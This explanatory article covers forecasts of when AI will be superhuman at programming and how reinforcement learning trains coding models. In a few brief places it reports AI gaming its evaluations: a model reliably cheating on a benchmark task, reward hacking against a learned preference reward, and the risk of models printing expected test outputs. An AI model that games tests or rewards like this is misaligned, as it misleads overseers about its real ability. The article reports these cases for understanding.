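# When will AI be superhuman at programming? The forecasts, and the reinforcement learning and active learning behind them

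## What would count as superhuman programming?

Large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, have been writing computer programs since the early 2020s. An AI would be superhuman at programming if it outdid the best human programmers. Forecasters care about the date partly because AI companies' products are software, so an AI that programs better than a company's engineers could speed up work on its successors.

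The forecasts disagree partly because "superhuman" has more than one meaning. It can mean winning a programming contest, which an AI did in 2026, or replacing the engineers of a large company, which no AI has done yet. How soon one will depends a good deal on exactly what it has to replace.

### How a coding model is made

A company trains a coding model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and code, which gives it broad knowledge of programming languages and how people use them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program scores each attempt (often by running the code against tests), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Between these stages, developers often add supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions.

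*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports training Nano-CC, a small model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, on 22,000 selected problems, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. This raised the model's score on the 2025 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, from 130 points to 291. A procedure that let the model write, evaluate and refine many solutions raised the score to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. A model's result therefore depends on how much computation it can use on each problem as well as on its training.

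An agent is a model that works through many steps on a computer, reading files, running commands and using the results in its next step. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare models with each other or with people.

### Contest problems and software engineering

A contest problem states exactly what the program must do. The solution is short, a judging program can check within moments whether it works, and nobody has to maintain it afterwards. The difficulty lies in finding a clever enough method before time runs out. Nearly 400 contestants spent two competition days on tasks of this kind at IOI 2026 in Tashkent, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

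Software engineers have to read code that other people wrote, work out what a colleague or customer wants, decide what to build, and change a running system without breaking the parts that other people rely on. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to quantify the gap between test tasks and this sort of work in *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. The eight-hour test tasks they looked at typically required changing about 250 lines of code in files totaling about 500 lines. They pictured real work inside an AI company as projects that change more than 20,000 lines in files totaling more than 500,000.

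Test tasks come with clear instructions and a scoring program, whereas an engineer may get a vague description of the goal and no tests. This difference is perhaps a bigger problem than size. Lifland and Jurkovic report that on one set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. An agent that gets ahead by trying things until its score rises has less to guide it when there is no score.

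### Four yardsticks

Contest rank is the easiest measure to interpret. The best human at IOI 2026, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 points out of 600. Ginsburg ran a system built on Ultra-CC, a much larger relative of Nano-CC, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions, and it scored 535.4. That is superhuman by rank, though IOI contestants are still at school. We can also infer little from it about performance on the half-million-line codebase.

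A fixed benchmark can resemble the job more closely. RE-Bench, from the AI-testing organisation METR, consists of seven engineering tasks taken from AI research, such as making the code that trains a model run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of them, dropping one because a model could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model from Anthropic, reliably cheated on it. Human experts reached a median score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored roughly 0.6 when it could submit the best of several tries. Lifland and Jurkovic took 1.5 as the level of the best human, but they expected that the first AI to reach that score would still lack some of the skills of a superhuman coder.

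Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates scores.

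A measure based on task length is harder to max out, because there is always a longer task. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and an AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate. This means the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person about five hours, not necessarily that it worked for five hours itself. There is no agreed time horizon that counts as superhuman. When Lifland and Jurkovic each guessed the horizon on METR's tasks that a superhuman coder would need, Lifland's median was ten years of human work and Jurkovic's was six weeks.

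The remaining measure is whether the leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers or its AI. This covers everything engineers do, including work that no benchmark tests. No company is going to run that experiment, so forecasters look for a measurable proxy. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026 and about 20x at the point where the company would rather lose its engineers than its AI.

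### Three milestones

Most of the detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and they use three milestones with precise definitions.

The superhuman coder (SC) is the most demanding standard for coding ability. Lifland and Jurkovic call an AI system an SC if its company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed is measured by finished work, so a job that takes the best engineer 30 days must take an agent one day on average. The agents must also be able to handle tasks from any of the company's researchers' specialties. At a company with 200 research engineers, an SC would amount to 6,000 agents doing the work of 180,000 engineers as good as its best one, using 5% of its computing budget.

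The automated coder (AC) is a much lower bar. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The test compares a company that has only AI with one that has only engineers. A model could therefore make every engineer five times as productive and still fail, if its work went badly wrong whenever nobody was checking it. A company that had an AC might still keep its engineers, since people and AI together could do better than either alone. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a stricter definition for use in calculations. An AC placed in a present-day company, and using 5% of the company's computing power, would be as productive on its own as the human coders would be without any AI.

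For the company with 200 engineers, an AC has to match those 200 as they are, while an SC has to match 180,000 of the best. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls SC only "somewhat stronger", because forecasters expect the cost of running a given AI to fall quickly once it exists. In 2025, Lifland's median estimate was that closing the whole gap in cost and speed would take about seven months of progress at the 2024 pace.

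Neither milestone requires an AI to decide what to program. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide AI research into running experiments, which is mostly coding, and choosing and interpreting them, which takes "research taste". They guessed that an SC would speed up coding about a hundredfold but AI software progress only about fivefold, because researchers would still need time to run experiments and think about the results.

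An AI that also did the choosing would be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a term whose definition has changed. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland gave SAR the same conditions as SC, with 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers, but applied them to the best researcher's whole job. The AI Futures Project later dropped both multiples. Its newer SAR must qualify as an AC and, using 1% of the company's computing, must also match the research taste the company would have if all its human researchers were as skilled as its best one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a company would rather fire all its researchers and rely on this AI than have the world's best human team with no AI.

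The same forecaster gives different dates for different milestones. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model, with Lifland's settings, put AC in late 2030 and SC about a year later. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, and he gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. With broader milestones, the gap can be implausibly large. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour.

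Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and use the same definition of AC, but the medians of their August 2026 forecasts, published in the same post, were more than two years apart.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability over many dates. The single year that people quote from it is usually the median, the date that the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for AC, in Lifland and colleagues, had a median of January 2030. It also gave a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070, and the range between those two dates is called an 80% interval. This interval starts about two and a half years before the median and ends about forty years after it. That shape is common because there is a limit to how soon something can happen but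 hardly any limit to how long it can take.

When a forecast has a long tail of later years, the most likely single year (the mode) comes before the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the scenario's team, explains that Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028 during the project, but the team kept 2027 in the title because it was still his modal year and changing it would have been annoying.

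Many forecasters publish both a mathematical model's output and an "all-things-considered" date, which they adjust for whatever they think the model leaves out. In April 2025, Lifland's preferred model gave December 2028 for SC, while his overall median was 2030. A single uncertain assumption can also change a model's output greatly. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that in the AI Futures Project's model, the assumption about whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

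Finally, the forecasts are conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no serious disruption of supply chains, and no slowdown imposed by governments or chosen by companies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group's forecasters admit that their documents had implied an allowance for such slowdowns, while some of them were assuming there would be none. They settled on forecasting what happens if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". A date forecast this way is earlier than the date one should actually expect, by however much one thinks governments or companies will slow development. The same applies to the group's forecast from November 2026, in which Lifland and colleagues all expect SAR to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

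These dates also refer to when the leading company has the system internally. The public might see it later, since Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that companies' internal systems are between a week and six months ahead of their public releases.

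## What have experts and company leaders predicted, and which predictions have come due?

Forecasts of AI's programming ability come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of experienced forecasters, and individual company leaders and commentators. Some of the predicted dates have now passed, so those forecasts can be checked. The dates from surveys have mostly been too late, and those from company leaders mostly too early.

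### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The medians of 2047 and 2116 in the previous section come from the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, the researchers wrote to about 18,500 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 (15%) responded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in 2025.

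Each respondent saw about four of 39 tasks, so each task drew around 250 estimates. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do the task. The other half gave the chance that AI could do it within 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The headline year for a task is when the averaged curve reaches 50%. The question format strongly affected the forecasts. For machines that outperform people at every task, the forecast reached a 50% chance in 17 years among respondents who named years, and in 34 years among those who gave probabilities.

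Several of the tasks were programming jobs. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, given a specification and no further human help. They gave the same odds for downloading an open-source language model and fine-tuning it to do better on a chosen benchmark. They expected AI to be able to find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source project by 2033, replicate a published machine-learning study by 2035, and carry out a new study and write it up to the standard of a leading conference by 2042.

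AI agents in 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the survey's website and fine-tuning tasks probably became feasible earlier than forecast. It is hard to say exactly when, because the survey counted a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system in under a year to do it. A task could therefore be feasible well before any AI system had done it.

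Respondents expected their own jobs to last much longer. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics. Perhaps researchers know how much of their work a list of tasks leaves out, though people in many occupations might say the same. Their estimates were not very stable either, and the predicted date for automating AI research moved about 22 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, with a confidence interval of 9 to 35 years.

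### A milestone that people can check

A 2016 survey by some of the same researchers asked when AI would be able to write readable Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a standard way to sort a list. The median forecast was 2026 in that survey, about 2027 in the 2022 survey, and 2025 in the 2023 survey. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk that graded the 2016 forecasts, dated the achievement to 2021. 80,000 Hours judges that AI could perhaps do the task in 2023 and definitely could by 2024.

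If Asterisk is right, the researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted that something would take five years when it had already happened. The survey's method may partly explain the error. Its fitted curves start at the time of the survey, so they cannot show that something has already happened, and half of the respondents were shown only dates at least ten years away.

The question's wording is another possible explanation. In the question, the system receives only a description of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work, whereas a language model has read many sorting programs. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, graded the first survey's narrow tasks, and a comment on the forum version reports a disagreement about the sorting task. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys, counted the milestone as unmet because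 the question required a particular method and type of neural network.

Across all the narrow tasks, the 2016 experts did fairly well. Levermore judged that they had expected nine milestones by early 2023 and that ten had arrived. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.19. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts' score would have been worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as distant, or closer by the same factor. Although they were too slow about code, they were not too slow about AI in general, and they were too fast about some games. For example, they had expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players by 2020, which Asterisk marked as a miss.

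### The 2026 forecasting panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters". Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the panel's April and May 2026 survey.

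The panel defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

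Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and would put the date for even odds some years later. The 2050 date is also a poor guide to programming, because an AI could replace every software engineer and still fail this definition if it were mediocre at law.

A second question was when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' date is twenty years earlier than the one they gave for an AI that can do every office job.

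The panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. This was an increase of about 1.6 hours in under three weeks, compared with the 1.9 hours that experts had expected by the end of the year.

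### Company leaders and sceptics

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made probably the best-known prediction about AI and code: "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." Jessica Taylor, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, marked it false "in the relevant sense" in *2025 in AI predictions*, adding that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. The quote also doesn't specify whose code Amodei meant, and the claim would be much smaller if it covered only one AI company rather than the whole world.

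Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be doing a mid-level engineer's work that year. He later made a guess that was easier to check, that within 12 to 18 months AI would be writing most of the code for Meta's AI projects, not counting autocomplete. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, spoke of "world-class programmers that're gonna appear within the next one or two years".

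Sceptics tended to give later dates or to predict that something would not happen. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the remaining problems with building AGI tractable but difficult, and said that "it just feels like a decade to me". His estimate was for AGI, and superhuman coding could still come much sooner. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the "Marcus-Brundage tasks", a list of challenges for AI that includes a test of reading comprehension. Taylor G. Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027 AI "will not substantially speed up software development projects". Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI had already doubled engineers' speed at the leading company by August 2026, which suggests that Lunt will be wrong, at least about AI companies.

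Some of this disagreement is about what benchmarks mean. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster benchmark progress. But forecasters can expect similar scores and still give very different dates. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who thinks benchmarks are a weaker guide to human-level AI than Lifland does. In 2025 Erdil put the probability that remote work would be fully automated within ten years at about 30%.

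### Predictions that come with a mechanism

A predicted date is more informative if the forecaster also explains what will cause the event, because observers can then check the explanation before the date arrives. Few of the predictions, as quoted in Taylor's collection, include such an explanation, and none of those about coding mentions reinforcement learning by name.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected time horizons to double about every 170 days, which would let AI complete two-week tasks with a 50% success rate around the start of 2028. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours in December 2025. At Greenblatt's rate, reaching 80 hours, or two working weeks, would take four doublings, or 680 days, and would happen in the autumn of 2027.

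The researcher known as Davidad guessed that "by December 2026 the RSI loop on algorithms will probably be closed". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI finds better methods for building AI. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic thought it nearly guaranteed that models would be capable of automating any white-collar job by 2027 or 2028, and wanted to "pull in the feedback loops with the real world". This is perhaps the closest any of these forecasters comes to describing reinforcement learning, since a model would learn from the results of its actions.

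A forum user called Testingthewaters predicted that within six months, research on models that keep learning while people use them would produce a small model that performed like GPT-4. The model would constantly update its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which would give it effectively unlimited memory. No such model appeared within six months.

### How the predictions turned out

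The table lists predictions relevant to programming that have come due by December 2026, and a few whose deadlines are very close or whose outcomes are already fairly clear. The verdicts on 2025 are Taylor's unless the table gives another basis.

| Prediction | Due | What happened | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: simple Python code, such as quicksort | 2026, 2027 or 2025, depending on the survey | Early. Asterisk says 2021; 80,000 Hours says 2023 or 2024 | Whether a model counts if it has read many such programs |
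| Victor Taelin, a programmer, in 2024: Taelin's company HOC will have an AI that "codes like Taelin" | End of 2025 | Wrong | Fairly little. The test was proving theorems in a proof assistant as competently as Taelin |
| Zuckerberg: AI does a mid-level engineer's work | End of 2025 | Doubtful. The best model METR had tested succeeded about half the time on five-hour tasks | Which parts of the job, and with how much supervision |
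| Amodei: AI writes 90% of the code | September 2025 | Wrong, according to Taylor | Whose code, and whether to count lines |
| Marcus: no system solves more than four of the listed tasks | End of 2025 | Right | What the result implies for programming |
| Testingthewaters: a small, constantly learning model at GPT-4's level | Six months after the 2025 post | Wrong | Which tests the model has to match GPT-4 on |
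| Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher: models work autonomously for full eight-hour days | Mid-2026 | Not at 80% reliability. Mythos stood at about three hours in May | The success rate, and whether the hours are the AI's or a human's |
| Zuckerberg: AI writes most of the code for Meta's AI projects | 2026 | Probably right. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies | How much human editing is allowed |
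| Schmidt: world-class AI programmers | 2026 or 2027 | Right for contests, where an AI outscored the best human in 2026 | World-class at contests or at engineering |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI: AI does any on-screen job better, faster and more cheaply | End of 2026 | Wrong so far for software engineering | Whether "able to" means without supervision |
| Davidad: the self-improvement loop on algorithms closes | December 2026 | Unsettled | How much human involvement a "closed" loop allows |
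| LEAP panel: a longest 80% time horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours | End of 2026 | Almost reached by 8 May, so probably too low | How far METR's tasks resemble ordinary work |

Taelin's prediction was wrong, but it was better made than most because it included a specific test and a deadline, and Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 on it. Schmidt's prediction would be hard to disprove, because an AI is nearly always world-class by some measure.

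### Writing the code and doing the engineering

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, yet no AI has replaced the engineers of a large company. Both can be true because writing code is only part of an engineer's job. If engineers spend a share *w* of their time writing code, and AI does a share *a* of that writing without taking any of their time, they work 1/(1 − *wa*) times as fast. If *w* is 30%, engineers work about 1.4 times as fast whether AI writes 90% of the code or all of it. To reach the 20x speedup that Kokotajlo associates with an automated coder, AI would have to take over 95% of the whole job.

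The remaining work includes explaining what the software should do, checking the results and correcting the agent when it goes wrong. *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this work is now the main bottleneck. It describes a "clarification spiral", in which an agent starts coding on a wrong assumption, the user rejects the result and explains further, and the agent then misunderstands something else. It also cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools but nearly half did not trust the output.

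Tests do not entirely solve the problem of checking. If an AI writes both the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the tests will pass. Someone still has to check whether the tests match what the user wanted.

Counting lines of code also overstates AI's contribution. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software repositories, Wang and colleagues found that agents' patches were consistently longer than the reference solutions. If people and AI each completed half of the tasks, but AI used twice as many lines, AI would have written two-thirds of the code but done at most half of the engineering, and less if people had to check its work.

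Wang and colleagues think working with people will remain valuable however good the models become, but this part of their argument is weaker than the rest. A model that asked better questions and checked its own work reliably, as an automated coder would have to, would take over much of the remaining job.

### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Some of the difference comes from who answers and what they stand to gain. The survey of AI researchers took about 16 minutes, paid $50 and offered no reward for being right. People working in industry, who were the most likely to have seen the newest systems, were also underrepresented. Their share of respondents was 61% of their share of non-respondents, according to Grace and colleagues.

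Company leaders see the newest systems, but they also sell coding tools, raise money and recruit staff, and predicting a short timeline helps with all three. This does not show that they are insincere. Anthropic also stated in writing that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. A leader who believed this would have made much the same public predictions as one who only wanted to attract investors. Leaders may also simply be generalising from engineers at AI companies, who adopt AI tools unusually quickly, and so expect everyone else to change too soon.

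The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts toward faster or slower progress. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* that a survey by the institute offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 but no "none of these" option. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had to choose a scenario that was too fast. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after criticism of a question that asked panelists to predict other people's judgements. Its 2026 question about AGI similarly asks whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later date.

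Taylor's collection includes twelve graded predictions about 2025. One was right (Marcus's), one was partly right, and ten were false or probably false, nine of them because they expected too much of AI. But Taylor warns that people who expect impressive progress are more likely to make notable short-term predictions. Researchers who expected little to happen in 2025 had less reason to announce it. It is also easier for sceptics to be right over short periods, because most dramatic events do not happen in any given year. Marcus's prediction, for example, would have failed only if one system had solved at least five of the tasks within months.

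Public forecasts also tend to move together. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only one of the forecasters it tracks moved their AGI date closer during 2025, while everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved it closer. They had all seen the same new models, so they were not necessarily overreacting, but ten forecasters who now agree on an earlier date provide much less evidence than ten independent forecasters would.

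## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to program?

Few of the predictions in the previous section explain why AI should keep getting better at programming. Much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning (RL). RL is easiest with contest problems because their solutions are quick to check. Training on software engineers' work is slower and more expensive, which helps explain why AI won a programming contest before it could replace a company's engineers.

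### One training step

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the computer picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same model can write many different programs for the same problem. RL researchers call the model the "policy".

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a detailed account of its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For its R1-Zero model, a training step went roughly like this:

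1. The training software drew 32 problems. Some were in mathematics, science and logic, and the programming problems came from contests and from bug reports on real software.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. An answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long (later 65,536), including the reasoning that came before the program.
3. For a contest problem, the software ran each program on hidden tests, which checked whether the output was correct and whether the program was fast enough.
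4. Correct answers earned a reward. Answers in the right format, with the reasoning separate from the solution, earned another.
5. The software adjusted the model's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 of these steps, producing about 5.3 million answers. The tests have to stay hidden because a model with access to them might write a program that just prints the expected outputs. This kind of reward is called verifiable because a program can compute it without human judgement.

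### From scores to an update

The last step needs some mathematics. Let *x* be a problem and *y* an answer. Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model writes that answer, and *r*(*y*) the answer's score. Training tries to maximise the expected score, a sum over all possible answers:

*J* = Σ π(*y*|*x*) *r*(*y*)

Developers usually train a neural network by calculating how a small change to each weight would change the score. Here, a small change to the weights does nothing to the score of any particular program. It only changes how often the model writes that program. The policy gradient makes use of this:

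∇*J* = E[*r*(*y*) ∇ log π(*y*|*x*)]

The term ∇ log π(*y*|*x*) is the direction to move the weights to make answer *y* more likely, and E is an average over the answers the model writes. In practice, the software samples some answers and raises each one's probability in proportion to its score, which requires no information about why a program failed.

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used this formula with four scores. A program got −1 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed a test and +1 if it passed them all. Raw scores can make the updates erratic. If all the scores were positive, for example, training would push up every answer the model happened to write, including the bad ones. *CodeRL* therefore subtracted a baseline, the score of the program the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token. Training then makes a program more likely if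 it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average direction of the update, because probabilities have to add up to 1 and an equal push on every answer cancels out.

A good baseline can be expensive. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the usual RL method for language models, trains a second model to predict scores, and this model is typically about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. An answer's "advantage" is

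*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the scores in the group.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages add up to +3.46 for the two passes and −3.46 for the six failures, so training shifts probability from the failures to the passes. This calculation of the standard deviation divides by 8, but some software divides by 7, which changes the advantages to +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) notes that this convention and the size of the group both affect the estimate.

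An attempt with the rarer result has a larger effect on the model. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, and if only one fails, its advantage is −2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers have to find problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a program passes despite containing a pointless loop, training makes the loop more likely too. Over many attempts this should mostly even out, because pointless loops also appear in programs that fail. The original formula also averages over the tokens in each answer, so a failed answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a failed answer of 1,000 tokens gets. Training therefore discourages long failures less. *OR Else* credits a later variant, Dr.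 GRPO, with identifying and correcting a bias toward longer answers.

The full GRPO objective also limits how far the model can move. DeepSeek's software generated 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the model after each batch, so by the last batch the model was no longer quite the one that had written the answers. GRPO therefore looks at the ratio ρ between an answer's probability now and its probability when the model wrote it, and maximises the average of

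min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*)

minus a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. The clip function holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, for example, there is nothing more to gain from a good answer once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. In the first RL stage for R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose limit, because a lower value could stop many tokens from contributing to the update. It also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still end up a long way from where it started.

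### Why programming suits this method

Supervised fine-tuning penalizes any departure from the worked solution, even if the model's program works just as well. RL needs only the problem and a way to check the answer, so the model can get credit for a method that no person has written down. It can also make as many attempts as the developer will pay for. *DeepSeek-R1* estimates that the RL and fine-tuning cost $294,000, excluding pretraining and assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each graphics processor.

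Essays have no such checker. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek used another neural network to predict which answer people would prefer. It found that the predicted reward could keep rising while the model got worse at contest programming, an example of reward hacking. DeepSeek limited this kind of reward to the last 400 steps of its final RL stage.

Tests don't always catch wrong programs either. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) read model-written programs for 50 contest problems, one per problem. All of the programs had passed every available test, but 62% were wrong. The researchers then made more tests by altering existing inputs, for instance by changing a number or swapping characters, and kept a new input only if 30 correct human solutions all gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. With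 about 200 tests per problem instead of 12, only 4% of the passing programs were wrong, though many were still too slow to count as real solutions. A developer who used the original tests as a reward could easily have trained a model to write wrong programs.

DeepSeek took a similar approach for some of its contest problems, whose official tests were not public. It had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases. It then threw out the cases that correct human submissions failed and, from the rest, selected ones that incorrect submissions failed.

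### From hand-built contest systems to general training

The two systems from 2022 now belong to history, but they show how much has changed. AlphaCode, the system that Li and colleagues built at DeepMind, used a form of RL that learned from solutions people had already submitted rather than from the model's own attempts. Much of its strength came from search. It wrote up to a million programs for a problem, discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted at most ten. In ten simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, it ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants, with an estimated rating of 1238. (Codeforces ratings work much like those in chess.)

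CodeRL was closer to current practice, since its model learned from tests of its own programs, but the gains were tiny. Le and colleagues started with a model that solved 2.00% of the problems in the APPS benchmark on its first try. Training that combined RL with further imitation of human solutions raised this to 2.20%, while RL alone lowered it to 1.64%. The starting model was probably too weak, since RL has little success to reinforce when nearly every attempt fails.

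By 2025, the starting models were far better. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares several of the company's systems on Codeforces contests held after the systems' training data ended.

| System | What it adds | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | An ordinary language model, for comparison | 808 |
| o1-preview | RL that trains the model to reason before it answers | 1258 |
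| o1 | Further training | 1673 |
| o1-ioi | More RL, focused on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi with a filter | Discards programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | A hand-built procedure for choosing what to submit | 2214 |
| o3 | More RL and no hand-built strategy | 2724 |

OpenAI's engineers designed the full strategy that o1-ioi used at IOI 2024. They split each problem into its scored parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. Software then grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs written by the model, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. The system scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the human field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal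 threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi could write programs good enough for a gold medal, but the system couldn't reliably pick them out when limited to 50 submissions.

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems. The model wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem, OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce, and o3 scored 395.64. On some problems, o3 checked its work by writing a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, running both programs on small inputs and comparing the results. OpenAI's engineers had built a form of this checking into the earlier system by hand, but o3 learned it during RL, presumably because checked programs were more likely to pass.

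This comparison is good evidence that general training can replace a contest strategy built by experts, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. o3 had much more training than o1, and the version tested on the IOI problems also had newer data. We can't tell how well o3 would have done with the hand-built strategy added, or how much of its lead came from RL.

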